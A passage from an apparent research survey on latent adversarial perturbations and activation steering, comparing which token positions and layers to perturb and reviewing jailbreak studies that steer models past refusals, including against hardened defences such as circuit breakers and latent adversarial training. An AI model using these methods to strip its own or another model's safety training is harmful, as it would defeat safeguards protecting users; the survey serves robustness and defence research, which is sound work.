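The law describes what an attacker can achieve with a good search. Tarasov and colleagues found that one vector controlled from 188 to 558 tokens in Pythia-1.4B, depending on the optimiser's learning rate. A multiplier measured with 300 steps therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

In text attacks, extra positions can make results worse. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) tested suffixes of different lengths on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 search iterations for each. Suffixes of 25 tokens worked best, and suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of optimising more variables. *LARGO* (2025) used a different search method on Llama 2-7B, and attack success rose steadily from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token suffixes. Because the two studies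 differed in both model and search method, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from each.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied what length means for a defence. They analysed a one-layer transformer without a softmax, whose attacker perturbs M examples in the prompt and has a separate norm budget for each. After adversarial training, their bound on the model's error depends on

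√M_test / M_train

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of perturbed examples in training and in the later attack. If the bound reflects what happens in practice, a defence against attacks four times as long needs training examples only twice as long.

Experiments with text suffixes on five language models showed a matching trend. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. The relation has not been tested for perturbations inside a full language model.

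### Exact text is harder than compliance

Forcing 128 random tokens means selecting one sequence out of about 2²⁰⁰⁰. Getting a chat model past a refusal is much easier, because many different replies count as success. Fort's models had no safety training, so we can't use the multiplier to estimate how many positions an attacker needs to get past a refusal.

It is also easier to make a model output ordinary text than random text, at least in newer models. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 1,568 tokens of a book into one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, about 4,900 bits for the book and 4,500 for the random words, because the model could already predict much of the book. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-1.4B, at 160 tokens against 139, which is consistent with Fort's remark that natural text made little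 difference in early trials.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) tested compliance directly by appending freely optimised vectors to harmful requests and checking the replies for refusal phrases. One vector succeeded on every request for three of the four models, and on 99.4% for the fourth, Vicuna. This measure is generous, since a request counted as a success if any reply sampled during the search avoided a refusal. On a stricter measure, based only on the first reply that began as intended, adding positions increased success on Llama 2 but made little difference on the other models. When one set of vectors had to work for many requests, adding positions reduced success on Vicuna from 87.1% to 71.2%.

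A vector that forces exact text may also work poorly for getting useful replies. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors in front of questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation, and left the original text in the context. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%.

Schwinn and colleagues did not limit the size of their vectors. Under a tight norm budget, a perturbation at a single position may have plenty of adjustable values but too small a norm to overcome a refusal. Perturbing more positions would then help mainly by increasing the total norm. Fort left size-limited perturbations to future work, and the later tests of exact control didn't limit size either, so the linear law remains untested under the kind of norm budget used in latent adversarial training.

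## Prompt positions, the final prompt position and generated positions compared

Two perturbations of the same size, each at a single token, can affect a reply very differently, because the position determines how the change reaches the output. Most experiments on this question use fixed or trained steering vectors, and only a few use perturbations optimised for one prompt.

### How a change at each position reaches the reply

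In the "Time flies" example, position 3 holds the last word of the user's text, position 5 is the final prompt position, and the reply starts with "fast" at position 6. Suppose a researcher perturbs the residual stream in a middle layer.

| Perturbed position | Effect on the first generated token | Effect on later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Through attention only | Through attention to the altered keys and values, and through the text already written |
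| 5 | Directly, up the remaining layers | Through attention to the altered keys and values, and through the text already written |
| 6 and each later position | None, because the model has already chosen it | Directly at every step, and also through attention and the text already written |

The model computes a prediction at position 3, but the software discards it. A perturbation there affects the output only if later positions attend to position 3 in a higher layer. A perturbation at position 5, the final prompt position, reaches the scores for the first generated token directly through the residual stream. If it changes that token from "fast" to "south", every later token continues from a different opening, even if no head attends to position 5 again.

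A perturbation of generated positions has to be applied again at each decoding step, so every new token is perturbed directly and also attends to earlier perturbed tokens. If attention were spread evenly over a 20-token prompt and its reply, one perturbed prompt token would get 5% of the attention at the start and 0.2% after 480 generated tokens. If all the generated tokens were perturbed instead, together they would get 96% by then. Real attention is far from even, but the example shows how the effect of a single perturbation can fade while that of a repeated one builds up. Within one layer the build-up is limited, because attention weights sum to one.

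When researchers optimise a perturbation by gradient descent, the gradient at every prompt position leaves out one of these routes, the effect of the first generated token on the second. The loss is a sum over the target tokens, L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T, and a search usually computes each term with the earlier target tokens already in the input. At the final prompt position, L₁ contributes to the gradient directly and the other terms contribute through attention. At earlier prompt positions, every term contributes through attention. Because the search supplies the opening tokens, a perturbation can reach a low average loss and still fail when the model has to write them itself, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B in the test by Tarasov and colleagues.

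No attention follows the last block, so a change there affects only the current prediction. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, describe steering there as equivalent to adding a bias to the token scores. They left the last layer out of their attack because such a bias easily makes a model repeat itself. The equivalence is approximate when the model normalises the stream before computing the scores. A last-layer change at the final prompt position could still influence a whole reply, but only by changing its first token.

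### Why latent adversarial training perturbs only the prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues had a practical reason not to perturb the reply. Each of their training examples for resisting jailbreaks pairs one prompt with two replies, a harmful one that the attacker aims for and a harmless one that the model learns to give.

If the attacker also perturbed the reply, it would optimise a separate vector for each token of the harmful text. These vectors would not fit the harmless text, which has different tokens at those positions and often a different length. Perturbing only the prompt avoids this problem. Because of the causal mask, the prompt activations are the same whichever reply follows, so the vectors are always applied to the activations they were optimised for.

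This reason applies to training and has little bearing on attack strength. An attacker who only wants to make one particular text likely could perturb the positions of that text too. The restriction also weakens the attacker in late layers. In the jailbreak experiments, the last of the four perturbed layers was layer 30 of 32, where very few attention sublayers remain to carry a change from an earlier prompt position to the reply.

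### Perturbing the current position at every step

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Activation Steering Attack. Before each new token, the attack adds a vector in one layer at the last position of the sequence so far. The first addition is at the final prompt position, and the rest are at generated positions.

In the random version, the vector is noise, rescaled so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation. Gu and colleagues describe their perturbations as minor, but a vector with n entries has length

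√(n(μ² + σ²))

so the rescaled noise is exactly as long as the activation it joins. If the mean is close to zero, noise of that length usually turns the activation by about 45°.

The gradient version replaces the noise with a direction computed from the loss on a short compliant opening. It uses a single gradient, so it is a weaker search than projected gradient descent, which refines the perturbation over many steps. The printed algorithm computes one steered activation, at the final prompt position, so the two versions may also differ in how many positions they perturb.

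Gu and colleagues ran the attack on 100 harmful requests, separately in every layer. Their main metric counts a request as a success if the attack works in at least one layer. A stricter metric is the success rate in the single best layer.

| Model | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer | Random, best layer | Gradient, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% | 100% | 55% | 73% |
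| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 100% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 99% | 41% | 82% |

The any-layer figures exaggerate the strength of the attack, since a model with 32 layers gives the attacker 32 attempts at each request. A success rate of just under 10% per layer would be enough to produce 96% if the attempts were independent, though Gu and colleagues found that a request vulnerable in one layer tends to be vulnerable in many. But the judge also has 32 chances to make a mistake on each request, and it agreed with human labels on only 79% of replies in a separate check.

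The best-layer figures are more informative, and by that measure the gradient helped in three of the four models. Results with random noise vary a lot between draws, with three seeds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct giving best-layer rates of 42%, 56% and 65%. The gradient version reached 82%, so an unlucky draw of noise probably doesn't explain its advantage in that model.

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, an earlier version of the paper, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why repeated perturbation should accumulate. The perturbation at one step changes the token the model writes, and the next step starts from that token and adds another perturbation. Consistent with this explanation, success rates rose as the replies grew from 20 to 100 tokens, and the KL divergence between the perturbed and unperturbed predictions increased over the first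 20 tokens.

Neither measurement isolates the effect of repeating the perturbation. A judge has more to find in a longer reply, whatever caused it. Once two replies begin differently, their predictions at the same position will differ more and more, even without further perturbation. A run with the same perturbation at only the first step would show how much the later ones add, but Gu and colleagues don't report one.

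### Stopping after one or five tokens

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) varied how long the perturbation lasts, using fixed steering vectors. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the final prompt position and stops after a set number of tokens. One-token steering changes only the final prompt position, and five-token steering also changes the first four generated positions. They compared both with full steering, which starts at the same position and continues to the end of the reply. None of the three changes earlier prompt positions, so the experiment measures what steering the generated positions adds to steering the final prompt position.

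Zhu and Zhu tested four models, two from Qwen3 and two from OLMo 3, on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive, being polite, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. They measured control as the share of replies that showed the intended behaviour, and capability as accuracy on multiple-choice questions or, for the formatting tasks, on the mathematics problems. For each model and task, they chose the layer and steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability.

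Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and lost less capability. For refusal in OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer increased control modestly but lost more and more capability. Across the five tasks in that model, steering one token generally preserved more capability than steering five, but gave weaker control. Full steering achieved the strongest control in some settings. Schedules that weakened the steering gradually, or adjusted it at each step, did not consistently beat a simple cutoff.

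The formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering can have a lasting effect. The model works through the problem, in replies of up to 4,096 tokens, before writing the line that the judge checks. A vector added at the start could still influence the form of that line. A lasting effect is less surprising for refusal. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" after steering at the final prompt position, then refused without further steering. It might have refused after that opening anyway.

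Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether the effect persists through the altered internal states or through the generated text. A cache swap like the one Dobre and colleagues used could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would keep the text written under steering, rebuild the keys and values without the perturbation, and let the model continue. If the behaviour persisted, the text alone would be enough to sustain it.

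Two features of the design limit what the results mean for attacks. The strengths tested for simple vector addition were a factor of ten apart, so the best strength for full steering may have fallen between two of them, which could make full steering look worse than it is. The safety task also measured only steering towards refusal. Brief steering may be less effective at removing refusals than at causing them, because a refusal is complete after a sentence, while the model could still change course during the many sentences of a harmful answer.

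### Trading positions for strength

Zhu and Zhu also derived how much stronger a push at one position must be to replace weaker pushes at several. Take one attention head and one query. Let aᵢ be the attention weight on position i, r the steering vector, and W_V the matrix that turns the stream into values. If the weights stay fixed, adding λr at every position in a set S moves the head's result by

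λ (Σᵢ aᵢ) W_V r, summed over the positions i in S

and adding βr at a single position j moves it by

β aⱼ W_V r

The two are equal when

β = λ (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ

If five positions get equal attention, a perturbation at only one of them must be five times as strong to replace perturbations at all five. If two positions get a quarter and three quarters of the attention, a perturbation at the first alone must be four times as strong, but one at the second alone needs to be only a third stronger. The best single position to perturb is therefore the one that later tokens attend to most.

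Concentrating the perturbation at one position uses more of a shared norm budget. Five equal pushes of length 1 have a total Euclidean length of √5, or about 2.2, while the single push that replaces them has a length of 5. The single push may also exceed the limit if each position has its own budget.

The fixed-weights assumption fails when r changes the keys enough to alter the attention scores. Let c be the change in a token's score from adding r once, and D the largest distance between any two of the original values. Zhu and Zhu prove that the two results then differ by at most

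(|c|/4) · [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)‖W_V r‖]

If r does not change the scores, c is zero and the match is exact. Otherwise, the bound grows with the square of β, so the rule is least reliable when one position substitutes for many.

Zhu and Zhu tested the formula in OLMo 3 7B by comparing steering at 128 positions with steering at one. Of the single-token strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average difference in attention output. This supports the formula well as a description of attention, but similar attention output doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. They also didn't use the formula to choose strengths for their main experiments.

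The rule also omits several things that matter in a full model. Attention weights differ across heads and queries, so no single β can match them all. The derivation holds the query fixed, but steering a generated position changes its query and directly shifts its prediction. The derivation also omits normalisation, which limits how far a strong push can move the value. Matching 128 equally attended pushes, each a tenth as long as the activation, would take a single push almost 13 times as long as the activation, and normalisation would remove most of that extra length.

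### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained steering vectors that are applied to a few prompt tokens and not at generated positions. They wanted a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The vectors work mainly by changing the prompt tokens' KV cache entries, much like the one-time cache edits of Belitsky and colleagues.

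A judge model gave each reply a concept score from 0 to 2. The overall score, also from 0 to 2, combines the concept score with scores for instruction following and fluency. The table shows each arrangement's best concept score and, after the slash, its best overall score.

| Steered positions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.97 / 0.65 | 1.17 / 0.86 | 1.27 / 0.93 |
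| Whole prompt | 1.12 / 0.54 | 1.41 / 0.71 | 1.58 / 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.83 / 0.69 | 1.03 / 0.77 | 1.24 / 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 0.82 / 0.70 | 1.14 / 0.92 | 1.33 / 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt put more of the concept into the replies than steering the prompt and the reply together. Adding positions could never do harm if each had its own vector and the search were perfect, but here all positions shared one vector. When that vector also acts on the reply, it necessarily perturbs the generated tokens, and training may keep it weaker so that the model can still write fluently.

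When Bao and colleagues steered only one end of the prompt, the last tokens gave higher concept scores than the first tokens in all three models, and also when they steered two or eight tokens. This is probably because the causal mask lets the last tokens gather information from the instruction, and the final one predicts the start of the reply. Combining both ends gave the best overall scores. These figures come from only ten concepts per model, and each is the best result of a search over training settings, so small differences mean little. The prompts were also short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a fifth to a third of the prompt.

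The side effects differed much more. Bao and colleagues applied the concept vectors while the models solved arithmetic problems. The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, the overall steering score on the same problems.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Written instruction to use the concept | 61.0% / 1.03 | 88.6% / 1.33 | 93.4% / 1.47 |
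| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5% / 0.36 | 68.4% / 0.49 | 78.2% / 1.04 |
| Vector throughout prompt and reply | 10.7% / 0.66 | 8.6% / 0.64 | 6.6% / 0.75 |

Steering throughout almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic, while prompt-only steering lowered their scores by 19 to 29 percentage points. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, and the four-token vector lost much of its steering effect in the two Gemma models. This fits the attention rule, since four tokens among a thousand probably get a smaller share of attention than four among twenty. Qwen2.5-32B did not show this loss, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the larger model's greater ability to take up the concept while still writing well.

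When Bao and colleagues added prompt instructions to avoid the concept a vector promoted, full-sequence vectors at full strength resisted best. Prompt-only vectors still offered the better compromise between resisting such instructions and keeping the model capable.

Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made for steering the full sequence can't simply be applied to a few prompt tokens, because the two kinds of steering work by different mechanisms and have different best directions. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that this doesn't hold for every vector. They used the same direction for one-token and full steering, and both worked well. But they had estimated that direction at the final prompt position, which is also where one-token steering applies it. Tone or refusal may also be easier to set by steering one token than a specific topic is.

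### The case for steering every position

Chen and colleagues argue for the opposite choice in an attack that steers models away from refusal. They train a linear classifier in each layer to separate activations that lead to compliance from those that lead to refusal, then move each activation along the classifier's direction until its score reaches a target. With ŵ as the direction, scaled to length 1, and b as a constant, the change is

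x′ = x − ŵŵᵀx + bŵ

This replaces the activation's component along ŵ with a fixed amount. Chen and colleagues point out that this operation has the form of a small adapter (a rank-one change to the weights plus a constant). They conclude that the steering should act on every token because a model's weights do.

The analogy is a weak argument by itself. Researchers can also restrict an adapter to chosen positions, and Bao and colleagues took their design from an earlier method that adapts models to new tasks through a few prompt tokens. The experimental result is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues tested twelve models hardened against jailbreaks and averaged the scores of three judges, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Steering all positions raised the average by 0.15 over steering response tokens only, to 0.44. (Refining the directions later brought it to 0.70.)

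The gains were especially large for models defended by circuit breakers and representation bending, which both train a model by altering its internal activations. Chen and colleagues suggest that these defences change the activations at prompt positions. If an attacker steers only the response, each new token still attends to prompt tokens that the defence has shaped, and these make refusal more likely. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. All-position steering did worse on a Llama 2 model trained to refuse even after a harmful opening, where it lowered the scores of all three judges, in one case from 0.49 to 0.29.

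These results conflict with the case for brief steering less than the two recommendations suggest. Chen and colleagues compared steering all positions with steering the response alone, so their experiment shows that prompt positions matter. They report no test of steering the prompt alone, so it doesn't show that generated positions are necessary. Bao and colleagues ran that test and found that steering the prompt could be enough, but they were inserting concepts into replies, not getting past a refusal. Chen and colleagues also wanted the most harmful reply they could get from a hardened model, while the other two groups gave heavy weight to preserving capability.

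One of the twelve models had been trained with the latent adversarial training method of Sheshadri and colleagues. When the attack steered every position in all layers but the last, the three judges scored the model's replies at 0.56, 0.69 and 0.89. Training against prompt perturbations in a few layers therefore doesn't guarantee safety when an attacker perturbs almost every layer at every position. The attack covered more positions and layers than the training did, and its perturbations were probably larger, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

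### Template tokens after the instruction

The token at the final prompt position may come right after several other template tokens. In the example template from *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025), six tokens precede the user's instruction and seven follow it. The seven include the marker that closes the user's turn, the word "assistant" split into two tokens, and two line breaks.

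In a model with a causal mask, these later tokens are the first positions that can attend to the whole request. They add almost no content of their own, so their activations are well suited to storing information computed from the request, including whether to refuse it. Every token of the reply can attend to them. They are also the same in every prompt, so researchers can compare activations between prompts without differences in the token at that position affecting the result. Zhu and Zhu, and Chen and colleagues, estimate their main steering directions at the last of these tokens.

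In a causal model, the template tokens before the instruction are useless for finding a difference-in-means direction because they can't attend to the instruction. Their activations are identical for harmful and harmless requests, so the difference in means is exactly zero. They can still be useful places to add a vector found elsewhere, since every later token can attend to them. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the first four tokens had an effect, though a smaller one than the last four.

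Excluding the template tokens from an optimised perturbation is thus a bigger restriction than one would expect from their small number. A user can't normally edit these tokens, but what the user types changes their activations. If the attacker may perturb only the user's words, the perturbation can affect the template positions only through attention, and it cannot directly affect the first generated token.

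### Models without a causal mask

Masked diffusion models instead start the reply as a row of blanks and fill them in over a series of denoising steps. At each step, they process the prompt and the partly filled reply together, and every position can attend to every other.

Tokens before the instruction can therefore hold information about the request. Shnaidman and colleagues extracted one refusal direction from template tokens before the instruction and another from those after it. They removed each direction separately from the activations at every position, layer and denoising step, so the comparison is about where the direction was extracted, not where it was removed. The table gives the share of replies to 100 harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase and, after the slash, the share that a safety classifier judged safe.

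| Model | No steering | Direction from before the instruction | Direction from after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 97% / 99% | 4% / 19% | 0% / 16% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 98% / 100% | 6% / 20% | 7% / 19% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 26% / 50% | 12% / 25% | 16% / 31% |

The two sources worked about equally well, and with 100 requests the remaining gaps are too small to rank them.

Shnaidman and colleagues also varied where and when they intervened in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Intervening at the prompt tokens produced most of the effect, while intervening at the response tokens alone had a much weaker effect. Early denoising steps mattered far more than late ones. The model generates its reply in blocks, and intervening only in the early steps of the first block worked about as well as doing so in every block. This resembles Zhu and Zhu's finding that a perturbation at the start of an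 ordinary reply can be enough.

The resemblance is limited because "prompt-only" means something different in these models. A causal model processes the prompt once and caches the result, so a perturbation there is applied only once. Without a causal mask, the prompt's activations depend on the reply, and the model recomputes them as the reply fills in. An intervention at the prompt tokens throughout denoising is therefore reapplied at every step, whereas in a causal model only steering at generated positions is repeated this way. The prompt's position before the reply can't explain why steering the prompt works better than steering the response. A more likely reason is that the early reply is mostly blanks, so the model gets most of its information about what to write from the prompt.

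## How closely perturbations resemble the effects of real text

A perturbation can produce the same reply as a prompt while putting the model into a state that no prompt produces. How likely this is depends on the site, the positions and how the researcher limits the perturbation.

### States that text can reach

A perturbed activation can take any value within its norm budget, but text can produce far fewer values because it consists of tokens from a fixed list. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a given layer has only 50,000 possible activations at position 1. At position 2 it has up to 50,000², because the activation there depends on both tokens. The template token at position 1 in the "Time flies" example has the same activations whatever the user types, so any perturbation there produces an activation that the user's text can't produce.

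Casper and colleagues point out that the function from one layer to the next is usually not surjective, meaning that the next layer has possible states that no state of the previous layer can produce.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. The result holds for both random and difference-of-means steering vectors. A researcher can choose a vector that makes one position match another prompt exactly, but the next position, with the same vector added, almost surely won't match. The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different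 activations and recovered prompts exactly from a model's internal states.

The theorem is only about exact equality, which makes it weaker than it sounds. A finite set of points takes up no volume in a continuous space, so changing a point by one part in a billion is normally enough to move it out of the set. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt could come to a steered state, which matters more in practice than whether the two match exactly.

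Bit counts give a rough estimate of how many perturbed states real text could produce. At 16 bits per dimension, an activation with 4,096 dimensions holds 65,536 bits, while a token holds 15.6. There are therefore about as many possible 4,200-token prompts as possible values of one activation, so bit counts alone can't rule out that some long prompt comes close to a given state at its final position. If a researcher perturbs all 50 positions of a 50-token prompt, the perturbed states hold 3.3 million bits, while the text holds 780. Prompts of that length can therefore produce almost none of the possible combinations of 50 perturbed states.

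### Why matching ranges, means or lengths is not enough

Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the observed range, and their wording suggests that they used one range for all neurons. If so, a single neuron with very large values would loosen the limit for all the others. They also tried measuring perturbation size on a normalised scale, to account for neurons' different ranges, and found no clear difference in the results.

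Even clipping each neuron to its own range would not guarantee that text could produce the resulting state. Suppose text can put two neurons only into the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and does so equally often. A perturbation changes these to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), respectively. Each neuron keeps the same range and mean, and each state still has length √2, but no text produces either new state. Clipping allows these states because it limits each neuron separately, without preserving how the neurons vary together. The random noise that Gu and colleagues rescaled to match an activation's mean and standard deviation has the same weakness.

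*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gives evidence that later layers treat real and synthetic activations differently. The study compared real activations with synthetic ones of the same length and measured how fast each grew through later layers. The synthetic activations grew much faster than the real ones at first, then slowly, and then at nearly the same rate as the real ones. The paper interprets this as the model moving unnatural activations towards a more natural region.

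The probability a model gives to a text is not a reliable check either. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), the researchers put two copies of a sentence in the prompt and perturbed the activations of one copy. Models could tell which copy it was unless the perturbation was very weak. Yet when the second copy was perturbed, most models gave it a higher probability than they gave the clean version. The researchers speculate that models track how far an activation is from the ones they would normally have at that layer and token.

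### Measuring likeness

A more useful test compares the perturbation with the change that a real prompt causes. Run the model on a prompt with an instruction and on the same prompt without it, followed by the same reply, and subtract the activations at matching tokens. Call the result Δ_text. Then subtract an unperturbed run from a perturbed one to get Δ_pert. The two can differ in four ways:

| Property | What to compare |
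|---|---|
| Direction | The cosine similarity of Δ_pert and Δ_text at the same layer and position |
| Size | The ratio of their lengths |
| Pattern across positions | Whether both are large at the same tokens and small at the same tokens |
| Downstream effect | The differences they cause in later layers and in the predicted tokens |

A relative error combines direction and size:

E = ‖Δ_text − Δ_pert‖ / ‖Δ_text‖

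If c is the cosine similarity and ρ is the length of Δ_pert divided by that of Δ_text, then

E² = 1 − 2ρc + ρ²

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and applying no perturbation gives an error of 1. A perturbation gives an error below 1 only if ρ, its length relative to the text's change, is less than 2c, where c is the cosine between the two. With a cosine of 0.5, the lowest possible error is 0.87, when the perturbation is half as long as the text's change. If the perturbation keeps the same direction but is twice as long as the text's change, the error is 1.73, which is worse than applying no perturbation.

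The right perturbation size depends on the layer. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured how much activations change, relative to their original size, when one prompt replaces another, and found that the change grows with depth. It was smallest when both prompts asked about the same attribute in equally specific terms, and largest when one of them was irrelevant. A perturbation budget set at the same percentage of activation size in every layer may therefore be modest in a late layer but extreme in an early one, compared with the effect of changing the prompt.

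Comparing whole activations, instead of differences between them, can hide whether a perturbation resembles the effect of real text, because natural activations may all point in almost the same direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes this comparison on Gemma 3. Across 3,000 trials, the middle 90% of cosine similarities between natural activations at the same position fell between 0.997 and 1. All the interventions kept a cosine above 0.99 with the original activation, and the paper counts them as natural, although a value of 0.991 would fall outside that range. In one experiment, the researchers replaced activations at two neighbouring positions with activations from another run. The cosine was 0.999 at both positions, but the replacement recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence at one and none at the other.

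### Prompts change some positions far more than others

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured Δ_text directly. They generated replies from prompts with an added instruction, such as one asking for sycophancy. They then ran the model on each reply again, with the instruction removed from the prompt, and took the difference between the two sets of activations at each token.

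The instruction had a strong effect at some positions and barely any at others. The strongest changes came at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have turned towards or away from the trait. Heyman and Vandeputte separated each layer's own contribution from the total accumulated up to that layer. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, while in other layers, interleaved with these, it had effects at many positions.

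A steering vector added with the same strength at every position can't reproduce shifts that vary in size across positions, even if its direction is perfect. If a prompt shifts the activations by 5 at two positions and by 0.5 at eight others, a constant shift of the average size, 1.4, has a relative error of 0.72 at the strong positions and 1.8 at the weak ones.

To imitate the pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors whose strength depends on the activation x at each token:

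x′ = x + α · max(0, w·x + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, w and b determine the strength at that token, and α sets the overall strength. These parameters were trained to bring the activations close to those that prompting produced. The table compares this method with constant vectors trained for the same objective. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how strongly replies expressed three personality traits when the replies were as coherent as those to a written instruction.

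| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Adjusting the strength for each token clearly helped when the vector was added in only one layer. When vectors were added in every layer, keeping the strength constant across tokens worked nearly as well, and better in one model. A perturbation can therefore have a strong effect even if its strength doesn't vary across tokens at the point of injection.

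The relative errors help explain this. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, single-layer methods had an error above 1 in the layer where the vector was added, meaning that the steered activations there were further from the prompted activations than unsteered ones were. In later layers the error fell below 1. Adding constant vectors in all layers also led to low errors. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the change towards the positions that prompting would have affected, which is consistent with the drift of synthetic activations towards natural ones. Measuring resemblance only at the injection layer can therefore understate how closely a perturbation's later effects resemble those of real text.

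The all-layer method with a separate strength for each token imitated prompted activations most closely. From layer 10 onwards, its error was lower than the error between differently worded instructions for the same trait. This is partly because the method was trained to minimise the distance to prompted activations, an objective that an attacker's search does not have.

Imitation was also harder for instructions about format. On Gemma 2 9B, written instructions succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best steering method without them. For several instruction types, training barely reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that one direction can't represent their effect. Some of these instructions contained a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for the whole instruction type can't specify that number.

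### What changing one token can reproduce

Besides their experiments on brief steering, Zhu and Zhu proved theorems about when changing an existing token can have the same effect as adding one.

Take one attention head and one query q. Let wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) be the weight of token j before the softmax divides by the total. Appending a prompt token p changes the head's result to

(Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ + w_p v_p) / (Σⱼ wⱼ + w_p), with j running over the existing tokens

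Changing an existing token n can have the same effect on the head's output as adding a new token p. Token n's weight must become wₙ + w_p, and its value must become the average of vₙ and v_p, weighted by wₙ and w_p. If wₙ is 1 and w_p is 3, for example, token n's new weight is 4 and its new value is one quarter vₙ plus three quarters v_p.

By Theorem 1, adding a single vector r to token n's representation can make both changes if some direction changes the key's dot product with the query without changing the value. One part of r sets the value, and the other, a multiple of this direction, corrects the weight. The condition is mild because the value matrix typically maps thousands of dimensions to about a hundred, so the directions that don't affect the value form a subspace with most of the original dimensions.

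The vector r is made for one query, q. If r and the context stay fixed, the match also holds for any query q′ for which q′ − q is perpendicular to both the change that r makes to n's key and the difference between the keys of p and n. In a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can vary freely. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the queries that meet this condition.

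Theorem 2 extends the result to m added prompt tokens and k existing tokens that all receive the same vector. An exact match for one query still exists, but there can be up to m + k directions in which changing the query breaks it. Steering more positions with one vector therefore doesn't make the match more robust. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, which uses normalisation and position encoding that the proofs leave out. As the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens rose, the space of query changes that preserve the match shrank and the errors generally grew.

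The theorems hold for one head in one layer, with every other representation fixed. In a full model, later tokens attend to an added prompt token in every layer, so their representations have changed before they reach that head. A vector in the residual stream also enters all the heads of a layer, and different heads may need different vectors. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate vector in each layer, but they don't claim that a whole model would then behave as if the prompt had been added.

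The theorems also don't show that a given perturbation corresponds to any token. They start from an added token and construct a perturbation, which may be large because nothing limits the length of r. This makes them compatible with the proof by Mishra and colleagues, since matching the output of one head is much easier than matching the model's whole state.

Zhu and Zhu also report that the vectors constructed this way correlate strongly with ordinary difference-of-means steering vectors. This suggests that these steering vectors point partly in a direction that text would also produce, even though adding them produces a state that text can't.

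### What successful jailbreak prompts change

Perturbations meant to stand in for jailbreaks are naturally compared with the activation changes that real jailbreaks cause. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured these changes by computing the difference between residual-stream activations for harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. They used activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction, and averaged the differences over 282 requests for each type of jailbreak.

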